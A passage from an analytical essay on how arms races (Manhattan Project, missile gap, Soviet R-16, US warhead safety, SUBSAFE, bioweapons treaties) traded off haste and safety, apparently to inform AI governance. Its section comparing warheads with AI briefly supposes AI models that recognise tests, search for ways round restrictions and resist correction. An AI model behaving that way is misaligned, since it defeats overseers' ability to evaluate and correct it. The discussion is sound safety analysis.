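While still racing Germany, the project did examine one way its own test might destroy the world. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the globe. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, took a train to warn Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the problem. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes his 1991 interview with Horgan, in which he recalled finding such a reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had Emil Konopinski make a fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

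Bethe (1946) explained the reasoning to the public. A bomb contains far more inert material than explosive, and the inert material absorbs much of the heat, so the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there comparable reactions take millions of years. The small hot region around a bomb also loses its heat quickly as radiation, whereas a star traps its heat.

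Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the technical argument against atmospheric ignition in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that a reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The three scientists assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse very readily when they collide, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion produced it. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only much larger bombs could reach. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

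Wiescher and Langanke stress this last point. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the July 1945 test, so in their view the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. Researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. Bethe had more confidence in the theory, which experiments on other light nuclei had confirmed. Even in the worst case he could think of, his result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

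Ord objects to who checked the calculation, because secrecy ruled out external review and the scientists had reason to want a favourable answer. He compares the calculation with the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which produced three times the predicted energy because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. An error of that size would not have overturned Bethe's result, but it shows that an expert group can overlook an important reaction. Ord suggests that an independent team could have done the analysis, even in wartime.

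Popular accounts often add that the project set a limit on the risk it would accept. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces this claim to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In this version, Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. The physicists compared energy gained with energy lost, which did not yield a probability, so it is unclear where either number came from. The threshold is too poorly supported to count as evidence of how the project weighed risk.

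Ord quotes a more revealing recollection of Compton's, that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this attitude is an enmity below 1, because Compton preferred even a Nazi victory to a disaster for everyone. But he never had to act on it. A few physicists did the calculation three years before there was a bomb to test, and they got the answer they hoped for. The episode shows that a racing project will carry out a safety check that takes little effort, but leaves open whether it would have accepted a long delay.

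Los Alamos took less care over a smaller and better understood danger. Surrounding a piece of plutonium with too much neutron-reflecting material can start a chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core by hand when he dropped one onto it. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core, with only a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory then switched to doing such experiments by remote control.

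Using simple spacers would have taken Slotin almost no time. Germany had surrendered and Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so neither man was racing a wartime enemy. Habits from the war may have played a part, but carelessness with a familiar procedure explains the accidents at least as well.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957, over a year before the United States, and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. American experts began to warn of a "missile gap". Most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at known bases, which Soviet missiles might destroy before the aircraft could take off. One *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the US State Department, described three programmes the Soviets might be following. The largest would allow them to severely damage most of the bomber bases by mid-1961.

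Daniel Ellsberg, who was an analyst at RAND in 1958, recalled that the Air Force and the CIA then expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Belfield quotes him remembering that he worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, among driven colleagues who felt they were working to save the world. Ellsberg did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

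Some of the evidence was less alarming. The winter tests of 1959–60 led analysts to report, in another *National Intelligence Estimate*, that Soviet development was orderly and not a crash programme. According to an internal CIA history (CIA, 1975), the agency's dispute with the Air Force over the size and pace of the Soviet programme began with the estimates of late 1959. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written for a CIA official, lists the competing forecasts from 1960. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest forecast.

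| Source and date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers ready in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 (for that month) | 10–25 |

Photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites led analysts to lower the figure. In September 1961 they had what *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) calls the first positive identification of Soviet long-range missile deployment sites. The conclusions, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), include a "sharp downward revision" of the earlier estimate.

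Many accounts give an even lower number. Ellsberg wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs, against about forty American ones, and Belfield dates the discovery to June 1961, but the documents do not support that date. In a memorandum of 6 September, also published by the US State Department, the official estimate is still 50 to 100 launchers, described as "probably too high". The number four fits a 1963 estimate, in which analysts found in retrospect that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers. Even if the true number in September 1961 was 25, the United States was ahead.

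John D. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that the commander of the US bomber and missile force wanted some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built. The new estimate may therefore have helped to limit the American build-up, but it did not stop it. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) reported no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers.

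### Mistaken races and reasonable fears

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that in both cases some of the ablest people of a generation believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and that the main effect of their work was to produce a dangerous weapon sooner. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US GDP in 1944, and Soviet spies stole enough information from it to speed up the Soviet bomb. ICBMs left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Belfield and Ruhl want governments to put more effort into finding out what a rival is doing before they join a race.

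They think such mistakes may be especially likely with AI, partly because, as the engineer Missy Cummings argues, a state could easily fake progress in it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev similarly bluffed about rockets, boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". A state that is behind may want its rival to think otherwise, even though the bluff encourages the rival to build more.

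The obvious objection is that nobody could have known at the time that the rival was behind. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race Germany, because the worst outcome was that Hitler alone would have the bomb. Ruhl made the same argument in a comment on Belfield's essay, where he suspected hindsight bias. The joint article accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942. The fear of Soviet missiles also had some basis, since the Soviets had tested first and could have built many more than they did. That basis was weaker by 1960, when the Army and Navy forecast a quarter as many Soviet missiles as the Air Force did.

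Two cases are also too few to show that states usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield adds the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American analysts predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but the Soviets had about 30. But he also mentions an American underestimate, a forecast that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when they needed four years. When a reader objected to the choice of cases, Belfield replied that he meant them as a cautionary tale, not a claim about which mistake is more common.

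It is also hard to say how much the American build-up drove the Soviet one. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites 1970s work by Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, against the view that the United States was the main instigator. The 1963 estimate gives this argument some support. By then the Soviets had finished or were building about 220 ICBM launchers, all at sites begun before December 1961. So they were expanding before most of the American missiles existed, though they may have been reacting to American plans.

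### Did the races outlast their reasons?

Both projects continued after the original reason for them had gone, and neither is known to have slowed down after its rival was found to be far behind. This counts against the simplest race models.

This history is weaker evidence of lock-in, because there is little sign that most people in either project wanted to stop. The Manhattan Project had a new target, Japan, in a war that was still killing Americans. Rotblat could leave, and few of his colleagues wanted to follow. After 1961 American leaders seem to have valued a large missile force for its own sake. A weapons program whose leaders keep finding new reasons to continue may be as hard to stop as one whose leaders want to stop but can't, but better information about the rival will do less to stop the first kind.

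Secrecy limited debate more than it limited knowledge of the facts. Groves and Stimson saw the intelligence on Germany and had the power to act on it. Wellerstein finds that by the end of 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos also seem to have understood that Germany was no longer the target. The order to Rotblat kept his colleagues from hearing that one of them had thought the news about Germany sufficient reason to resign. In July 1945 Szilard and some seventy other scientists signed a petition to limit the bomb's use, and according to Belfield the secretary of state, James Byrnes, kept it from President Truman.

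In the missile gap, secrecy did the most harm before the estimate of Soviet missiles was corrected. Ellsberg wrote that his access to secret estimates had been his "undoing", because it led him to spend years on a threat that did not exist. On 21 October 1961, a month after the new estimate, the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a public speech that the United States was ahead. Congress and the press therefore knew this before much of the build-up, although Belfield and Ruhl say that officials kept the true state of the Soviet force secret for years after the correction. The speech did not calm the Soviets. Belfield believes it humiliated Khrushchev, and nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

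Nobody seriously tried to end either race by agreement. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the Allies tell the Soviets about the bomb and bring them in as partners, hoping to prevent a later arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the plan. Ord thinks the Allies would have lost little by it, because Soviet spies already had many of the secrets Churchill wanted to protect.

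## Rockets and warheads in the Cold War: safety dropped and safety built

The missile gap helps explain why both sides kept building weapons, but not how carefully they handled them. In October 1960, Soviet officers broke their own safety rules to launch a new missile before a public holiday, and dozens of people burned to death. In the same years, American engineers, with help from some Air Force officers, were adding safety devices to warheads on an equally hurried schedule. Both happened within one arms race, so rivalry alone cannot explain the difference in care.

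### A launch for the anniversary

The R-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile that could stand ready for launch much longer than the older R-7, whose liquid oxygen boiled away. Its fuel and oxidiser were poisonous and corrosive, and they caught fire on contact with each other. Its designers were aiming for a first launch in July 1961 and were ahead of schedule. Then, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved the launch forward to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

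The rocket reached its launch pad at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, on 21 October, and crews fuelled it two days later. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what followed from memoirs and from documents published since 1989. The rules required all non-essential people to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and the chief designer, Mikhail Yangel. Fuel began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute, a rate the managers accepted. Technicians then tried to open a seal in the second stage, but faulty circuits in the control panel opened seals in the first stage instead. With those seals gone, the rocket could stand fuelled for no more than two days. Minutes later, small explosive charges on one engine's valves went off by themselves, and a power distribution unit failed.

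General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the test range, later claimed that his team proposed draining the tanks and removing the rocket. There was no procedure for draining it, and corrosion would have made this missile unusable for another attempt. The proposal was not adopted, and by some accounts Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. Technicians replaced the valves and the power unit while the rocket stood fuelled. Eyewitnesses recalled that on 24 October Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin about when the rocket would fly. After another delay he went to the pad and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the rocket. Gerchik, who served under him, could not make him leave.

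The explosion came from doing steps in the wrong order. After a series of tests, a device that switches on the rocket's systems in sequence was still in its post-launch position. Resetting it would have been harmless with the power off, but the crew had already switched on the batteries and opened the second stage's seals, so only one valve kept the propellants out of the engine. When somebody reset the device, it sent that valve a command meant as a backup for use in flight. The second-stage engine lit at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, and burned through the full tank beneath it. Around 250 people were near the rocket. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom hoped to talk him into another delay.

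Estimates of the death toll still differ. An official list from that October gives 74 killed on the pad. Another 16 people died of their injuries and searchers found two more bodies, bringing the total to 92. The Soviet government said 54 in 1989, and a Russian state commission said 78 in 1994. The rocket designer Boris Chertok put the number at 126, and the Russian space agency has accepted that it could be from 60 to 150.

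Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised bereaved families to tell the same story. At first, officials would not tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. The Soviet press did not reveal the explosion until 1989. The investigators, led by the future Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who had trusted the rocket too much, but punished nobody. In *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) suggest a deeper cause: a failure of safety management rooted in Soviet culture and politics.

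The arms race led the Soviet Union to build the R-16 and created the general urgency, but it did not require a launch before the holiday, since no American decision depended on that timing. Following the rules would have meant losing one rocket and probably a few weeks. The safety measures were therefore feasible, but the head of the service that would use the missile refused them, and the officers who should have enforced the rules were his subordinates. Despite the consequences of this haste, the R-16 flew successfully in February 1961, five months before the original target.

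### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Events took a different course after two accidents in the race to the Moon. On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 cabin killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. NASA's review board suspected an electrical fault and blamed poor engineering. Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when both parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet investigators concluded that the main parachute had been held too tightly in its container for a smaller parachute to pull it out.

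Both inquiries concentrated on hardware. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) compared these two accidents with six later ones and also looked at management. Weak control of schedules was among the nine most frequent causes, along with incomplete procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Soyuz 1 fits this description, since it carried a crew even though every earlier uncrewed Soyuz flight had gone wrong.

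NASA then flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the cabin and the hatch, and it still reached the Moon first. A front-runner in a public race can therefore take a long delay and still win. The Soviet Union also stopped flying cosmonauts for 18 months of that period, so NASA lost less of its lead than it might have. The two governments had no agreement to pause, but each had lost crew members whose deaths it could not hide.

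### A warhead designed in seven months

American warheads are a better test of safety under military control, because the work was secret and the people in charge wanted weapons quickly. Much of the insider account comes from William Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia, the government laboratory that designed the warheads' electrical and mechanical parts. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) is open about his own part in the disputes and usually takes Sandia's side.

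After Sputnik, the warhead for the first American long-range missiles had the highest national priority. Tests showed that the original design was unsafe, and in early 1958 Sandia gave itself seven months to develop the electrical system for a replacement. The designers left out one arming switch as unnecessary, because the warhead needed two separate electrical signals to go off and the missile would send them only in flight. But an Air Force safety group reviewed the design that January and saw that anyone who understood the circuits could supply the signals by hand, with a little equipment and time, and cause a full nuclear explosion.

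The group proposed to rely on guards. Robert Peurifoy, Stevens' supervisor, also wanted a physical barrier, and chose a switch that would close only when it sensed the forces of a missile's flight. The Army arsenal that made the equipment connecting warhead to missile objected that switches designed to respond to re-entry might interfere at a critical moment. Peurifoy's team turned the switches round so that they responded to the launch instead. The Air Force group endorsed the idea, and the Air Force had kits for its warheads by August 1959. According to Stevens, the Army never accepted that the switches were necessary.

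This is what the race models predict for a safety measure that causes little delay. Crews could fit the switches to finished warheads, so the switches did not delay the missiles. Stevens says that Sandia's staff treated delivery dates as absolute and, as far as he knows, never missed one. Safety work had to fit around those dates.

Safety improvements could also arrive too late. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and the other broke apart in a field. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs safer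 in such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, the Air Force took every bomb of that type out of service until it had been modified. Stevens adds that he knew of no procedure for checking whether such modifications reached the weapons on time.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock meant to stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authority. The earliest version was a switch inside the warhead that closed part of the arming circuit only after receiving the right series of electrical pulses. These locks do little to protect a bomb in a fire or a crash.

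Concern about control of the weapons in Europe prompted the adoption of the permissive action link, a coded switch. In December 1960 members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured NATO bases and worried about how firmly the United States controlled the weapons it had placed with its allies. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, had recently seen a coded switch at Sandia and realised that it could help. Several high-level studies followed in 1961, and some concluded that guards were enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The services also objected to Sandia's original name, "prescribed" action link, and insisted on "permissive".

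In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June, President Kennedy decided to put locks on every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He chose the widest option in a paper filed with the memorandum, over locking only the most dangerous weapons in Europe or leaving out those of American units. Sandia and the other laboratories received an extra $23 million. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the same urgency as the most important weapons programmes.

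The order came 18 months after the committee's tour, which was quick for a change many officers disliked. Stevens remembers "hostility" towards a senior Pentagon official who supported the locks. A weapons scientist who kept arguing for more advanced locks could not get clearance for a later tour of the European bases, and people there openly said his arguing was the reason. Kennedy's order did not cover the strategic bombers and missiles based in the United States. For those weapons, the services could argue that a lost or delayed code might prevent retaliation.

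### Accidents in Spain and Greenland

Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core, which a crew inserted shortly before use. In the later 1950s the armed services changed to sealed weapons that were always complete and ready. This meant an accident could set off the conventional explosive with the nuclear material already inside.

In normal use, the explosive goes off at several points at once and squeezes the core evenly. A bullet, a fire or a crash would probably set it off at one point, squeezing the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if the nuclear energy released by such a detonation is no more than the energy of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The explosive itself can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium.

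In 1967 the laboratories found that some designs met this standard less well than most people had assumed. If the explosion began at the worst point, the chance of a larger nuclear yield was about 1 in 1,000. One could still claim a risk of 1 in a million by multiplying this figure by the chance, perhaps also 1 in 1,000, that an accident would strike that point. Stevens considers such multiplication a weakness of the whole method, because errors in the separate estimates build up. In April 1968 the Pentagon closed this gap by requiring that the chance of a yield above four pounds be no more than 1 in a million, wherever the explosion started.

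By then two accidents had shown that a sealed weapon could spread plutonium even without a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on the ground and spread plutonium over farmland. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and the Navy searched the sea for another bomb until April. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland. The conventional explosive in its bombs detonated, and the clean-up took four months.

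These accidents happened in other countries, where the United States had to negotiate over the clean-up and reporters followed the search. The Air Force reduced its airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. According to Stevens, it also reduced the flights because they were expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. The accidents may therefore have ended a practice that the military no longer needed much.

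### Old bombs on alert

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, set a new limit on the risk that a warhead's electrical system would set it off by mistake. The old limit was one in a million, but it did not specify whether this applied to each weapon or to the whole stockpile, or over what period. If it applied to each weapon, it allowed a risk of 1 in 100 across a stockpile of 10,000. Walske's limit was one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, which lowered the allowed risk for the same stockpile to 1 in 100,000. For a warhead in an accident, the limit was one in a million.

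Sandia spent the next four years on a design that could meet this standard. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, names its three principles as isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. A barrier isolates the parts that fire the weapon from stray electricity. A switch called a strong link provides the only path through the barrier, and it opens that path in response to a complicated signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate. If a fire threatens the barrier, a part called a weak link fails first and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. Engineers had learned that such protection was necessary by burning and crushing weapon parts. Heat could make the insulation on a circuit board conduct electricity, sending current along unplanned paths.

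Walske had understood from the laboratories that his standard would add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. That may have been roughly true of new weapons, but the standard did not apply to the thousands of older ones, and fixing those meant spending money and taking them off alert. In 1974 Peurifoy proposed rebuilding several types of bomb that stood loaded on aircraft. The first opposition came from inside Sandia, where two vice-presidents argued that a rebuild would imply past mistakes and waste resources, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then took the proposal to the general in charge of the government's weapons programme, who did not act on it.

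That November Fowler put the warning in writing. He asked the government to retire or rebuild seven types of weapon, replace four others, and meanwhile keep them on alert only where national security absolutely required it. The government responded with a series of studies, which Stevens considers mostly a way of delaying. An improvement programme followed, but a presidential task group found in 1985 that carrying it out had taken more than five years. In 1988 Peurifoy invited the senior council on nuclear weapons to hear his concerns and got no answer. A review led by Gordon Moe that year warned that attention to safety had waned. The government took the last of the older weapons off alert in 1990, 22 years after Walske's standard and 16 after Fowler's letter, and only after a leak to the press and an inquiry by a congressional panel.

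Even weapons with the new design did not always have its full protection. One of the first was a bomb for F-4 fighters in Europe, but the ageing F-4 could not send the strong link its signal in flight. The Air Force bypassed the strong link on the ground, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert without one of their two main safety features. Stevens had argued that the ground crew could send the signal later, when they entered the code for the lock. The Department of Defense describes its goal as "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and in this case the Air Force put the operational requirement ahead of safety.

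### The loss of the Thresher

The US Navy acted much faster after it lost a submarine. The USS Thresher, the first of a new class and the most advanced submarine of its time, sank during deep-diving tests on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, the likely cause was a series of failures that began when a seawater pipe burst in the engine room. The Naval Submarine League describes a strained building programme, with five new designs and eleven navy yards at work on submarines.

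The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, as NAVSEA recounts, and within two months it had set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*, gives the programme's narrow purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if it does not. The Navy must document the materials and work for the parts that serve this purpose, and auditors check the records. A submarine without certification may not dive to its full depth. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, told Congress that the technical requirements were the responsibility of the Navy's deputy commander for design and engineering, his own post at the time. A captain in a hurry to get to sea therefore cannot relax them.

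Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, including the Thresher. It has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968. The Scorpion was not fully certified because the Navy had postponed some of the work to return it to service sooner. The cause of its loss is still disputed. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who chaired the programme's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

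The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses had already become rarer before it began. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about eight more in the next half-century. The difference is too large to attribute to luck, though better designs and training probably account for part of it.

### Secrecy and learning

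Researchers disagree about whether military organisations can reliably prevent accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied aircraft carriers in the 1980s, thought some can. In their view, an organisation can run a dangerous technology with very few accidents if its leaders make safety a priority and it has back-ups for people and equipment, trains constantly and learns from its mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow expected serious accidents sooner or later wherever a system is so complicated and fast that small failures combine before anyone can step in.

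The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that the evidence favoured Perrow. Officers had reasons to play down errors that could end careers. Secrecy and rivalry between organisations kept lessons learned in one unit or service from reaching the others. Back-ups could also create new dangers. For example, the bomber that crashed at Thule was monitoring a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the crash had destroyed the station, or a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the sudden silence for the start of a war.

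Stevens agrees with the high-reliability researchers more than with Sagan, but several of his stories support Sagan. When a Sandia engineer reviewed past accidents in the late 1950s, he found little data and no channel for telling his colleagues about the next one. This helped bring about a joint accident centre in 1958. After a bomber crashed in Maryland in 1964, an Air Force team wanted to limit media coverage, so it prepared to remove the plane's two bombs quickly with heavy machinery before anyone knew what condition they were in. Sandia's representative had to object. Another Sandia engineer, Tom Brumleve, wrote a paper called *Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety*. His managers recalled it and kept one copy on file, partly because they feared how Sandia's critics would interpret it.

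Other episodes are closer to the high-reliability view. Brumleve's complaints led to a management review and then to a department for weapon safety. Sandia also had a vote in the safety groups that reviewed each weapon. In 1967 its representative refused to approve a plan to lower a nuclear explosive down a test shaft with a safety device removed, and the organisers had to postpone the test. The test director tried to have him taken off such groups but failed.

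Defenders of the military can also point out that no American weapon has ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield. That is limited evidence of safety, because the Pentagon lists only 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. With no nuclear explosions in 32 accidents, the chance per accident could still be as high as 9 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level), about 90,000 times Walske's limit. Confidence in the newer weapons therefore has to come from their design and from tests of their parts.

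### Why some fixes came quickly

The time between warning and action varied from two months to 16 years.

| Measure | Warning | Action | Effect on readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-sensing switches | January 1958 | Kits by August 1959 | None, after a redesign |
| Coded locks in Europe | December 1960 | Order in June 1962 | Crews need a code |
| SUBSAFE | April 1963 | Programme by June 1963 | Submarines stay shallow until certified |
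| Removing older weapons from alert | November 1974 | Complete in 1990 | Fewer weapons ready to use |

The effect on readiness explains only part of this. The Navy accepted depth limits on its whole submarine force, which was a real military sacrifice in 1963. But a submarine lost on a training dive cannot fight, and the people who ran the programme had served with crews like the one that died. SUBSAFE protected the Navy's own submarines and crews, which it valued most. An accidental nuclear explosion would mainly have hurt civilians, while an officer whose bombs were not ready would have failed at his assigned task.

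Public knowledge of the dangers mattered too. Nobody could hide the loss of the Thresher or the plutonium in Spain. At first, only people with security clearances knew about the danger in the older bombs, and the last resistance to fixing them ended soon after newspapers reported it. The Soviet Union hid the R-16 explosion from its public for 29 years, so no newspaper or parliament could ask why the head of the missile forces had been sitting beside a fuelled rocket.

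The fixes also differed in whether they could wait. Any submarine might have had the Thresher's faulty pipework, so every deep dive risked another loss. The older bombs had not exploded yet, and officials could always tell themselves that a replacement was on the way. Waiting was more useful with the launch-sensing switches, because the Air Force could have its warheads on time and fit the switches later. Nedelin could not put safety off in the same way, because draining the rocket meant missing the anniversary.

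None of the American measures needed an agreement with the Soviet Union, but most needed someone outside the service that owned the weapons, such as Kennedy, a congressional committee or a laboratory with a vote. Air Force reviewers caught the flaw in the 1958 warhead and the Navy created SUBSAFE, but the locks and the rebuilding of old bombs came largely from civilians, over the objections of officers. A security agency in sole charge of a secret project would have had fewer outsiders to overrule it.

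### Where warheads differ from AI

A warhead has no goals and does not act on its own. It behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so engineers can burn a circuit board in a laboratory and learn what a fire would do to a bomb. They would learn less from testing an AI model that can recognise the tests. A strong link works because lightning and fire do not search for the right signal, whereas an AI system that wanted to get past a restriction might search for a way round it.

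Warheads are also safe mainly because their safety devices keep them inert until someone with authority wants them to explode. An AI system, however, is useful only while it is running, so its developers have to make it safe in operation. They have no agreed equivalent of the four-pound limit, and nobody can calculate a one-in-a-million chance of losing control from the properties of a few switches.

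The military's own interests may be a better guide to which safety measures it would accept. Armed forces had some reason to accept launch-sensing switches, which kept weapons under command, and would have a similar reason to want obedient AI. They resisted safety measures that made a weapon slower to use, and they could delay because a bomb with an old electrical system would sit in its bunker until somebody rebuilt it. Developers could not delay in the same way with an AI system that resisted correction, and would have to solve the problem before they ran it.

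## Two treaties: the ban on biological weapons and the ban on intermediate-range missiles

The first attempt to control atomic weapons by treaty, in 1946, failed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. In June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed international control of atomic energy. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of control was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with a ban, under which states would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The Soviets also objected, in Time's later summary, that inspection was incompatible with national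 security. Stalin accepted inspection in principle that autumn, but he would not give up the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and the plan failed. A compromise on the order of steps might not have saved it. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. It also quotes Gromyko as saying, decades later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up American ones.

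Two later treaties took opposite approaches to inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union was already violating it when it took effect. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's factory gates and destroyed every missile they had declared.

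### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft provided for on-site inspection and banned research, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. States signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

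At the end of 1971, when the treaty was nearly ready, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Scientists were to use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs hardier, deadlier and resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Much of the work went to the new Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. According to Leitenberg, the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of its plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, put the total workforce at about 70,000.

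Only the Soviet Union was racing. Leitenberg finds that Soviet intelligence never located an American programme after 1971, because there was none. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports that the Americans were continuing in secret, but after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that these reports had not influenced the Soviet decision. The White House learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

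*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the Soviet program partly to the biologists themselves. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading scientists used the promise of new weapons to bring genetic engineering into the country. The records of the decision remain secret, and the Biopreparat staff who later spoke about the program had lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached it. The motive is therefore uncertain, but nobody has shown that it was fear of a close rival.

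### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

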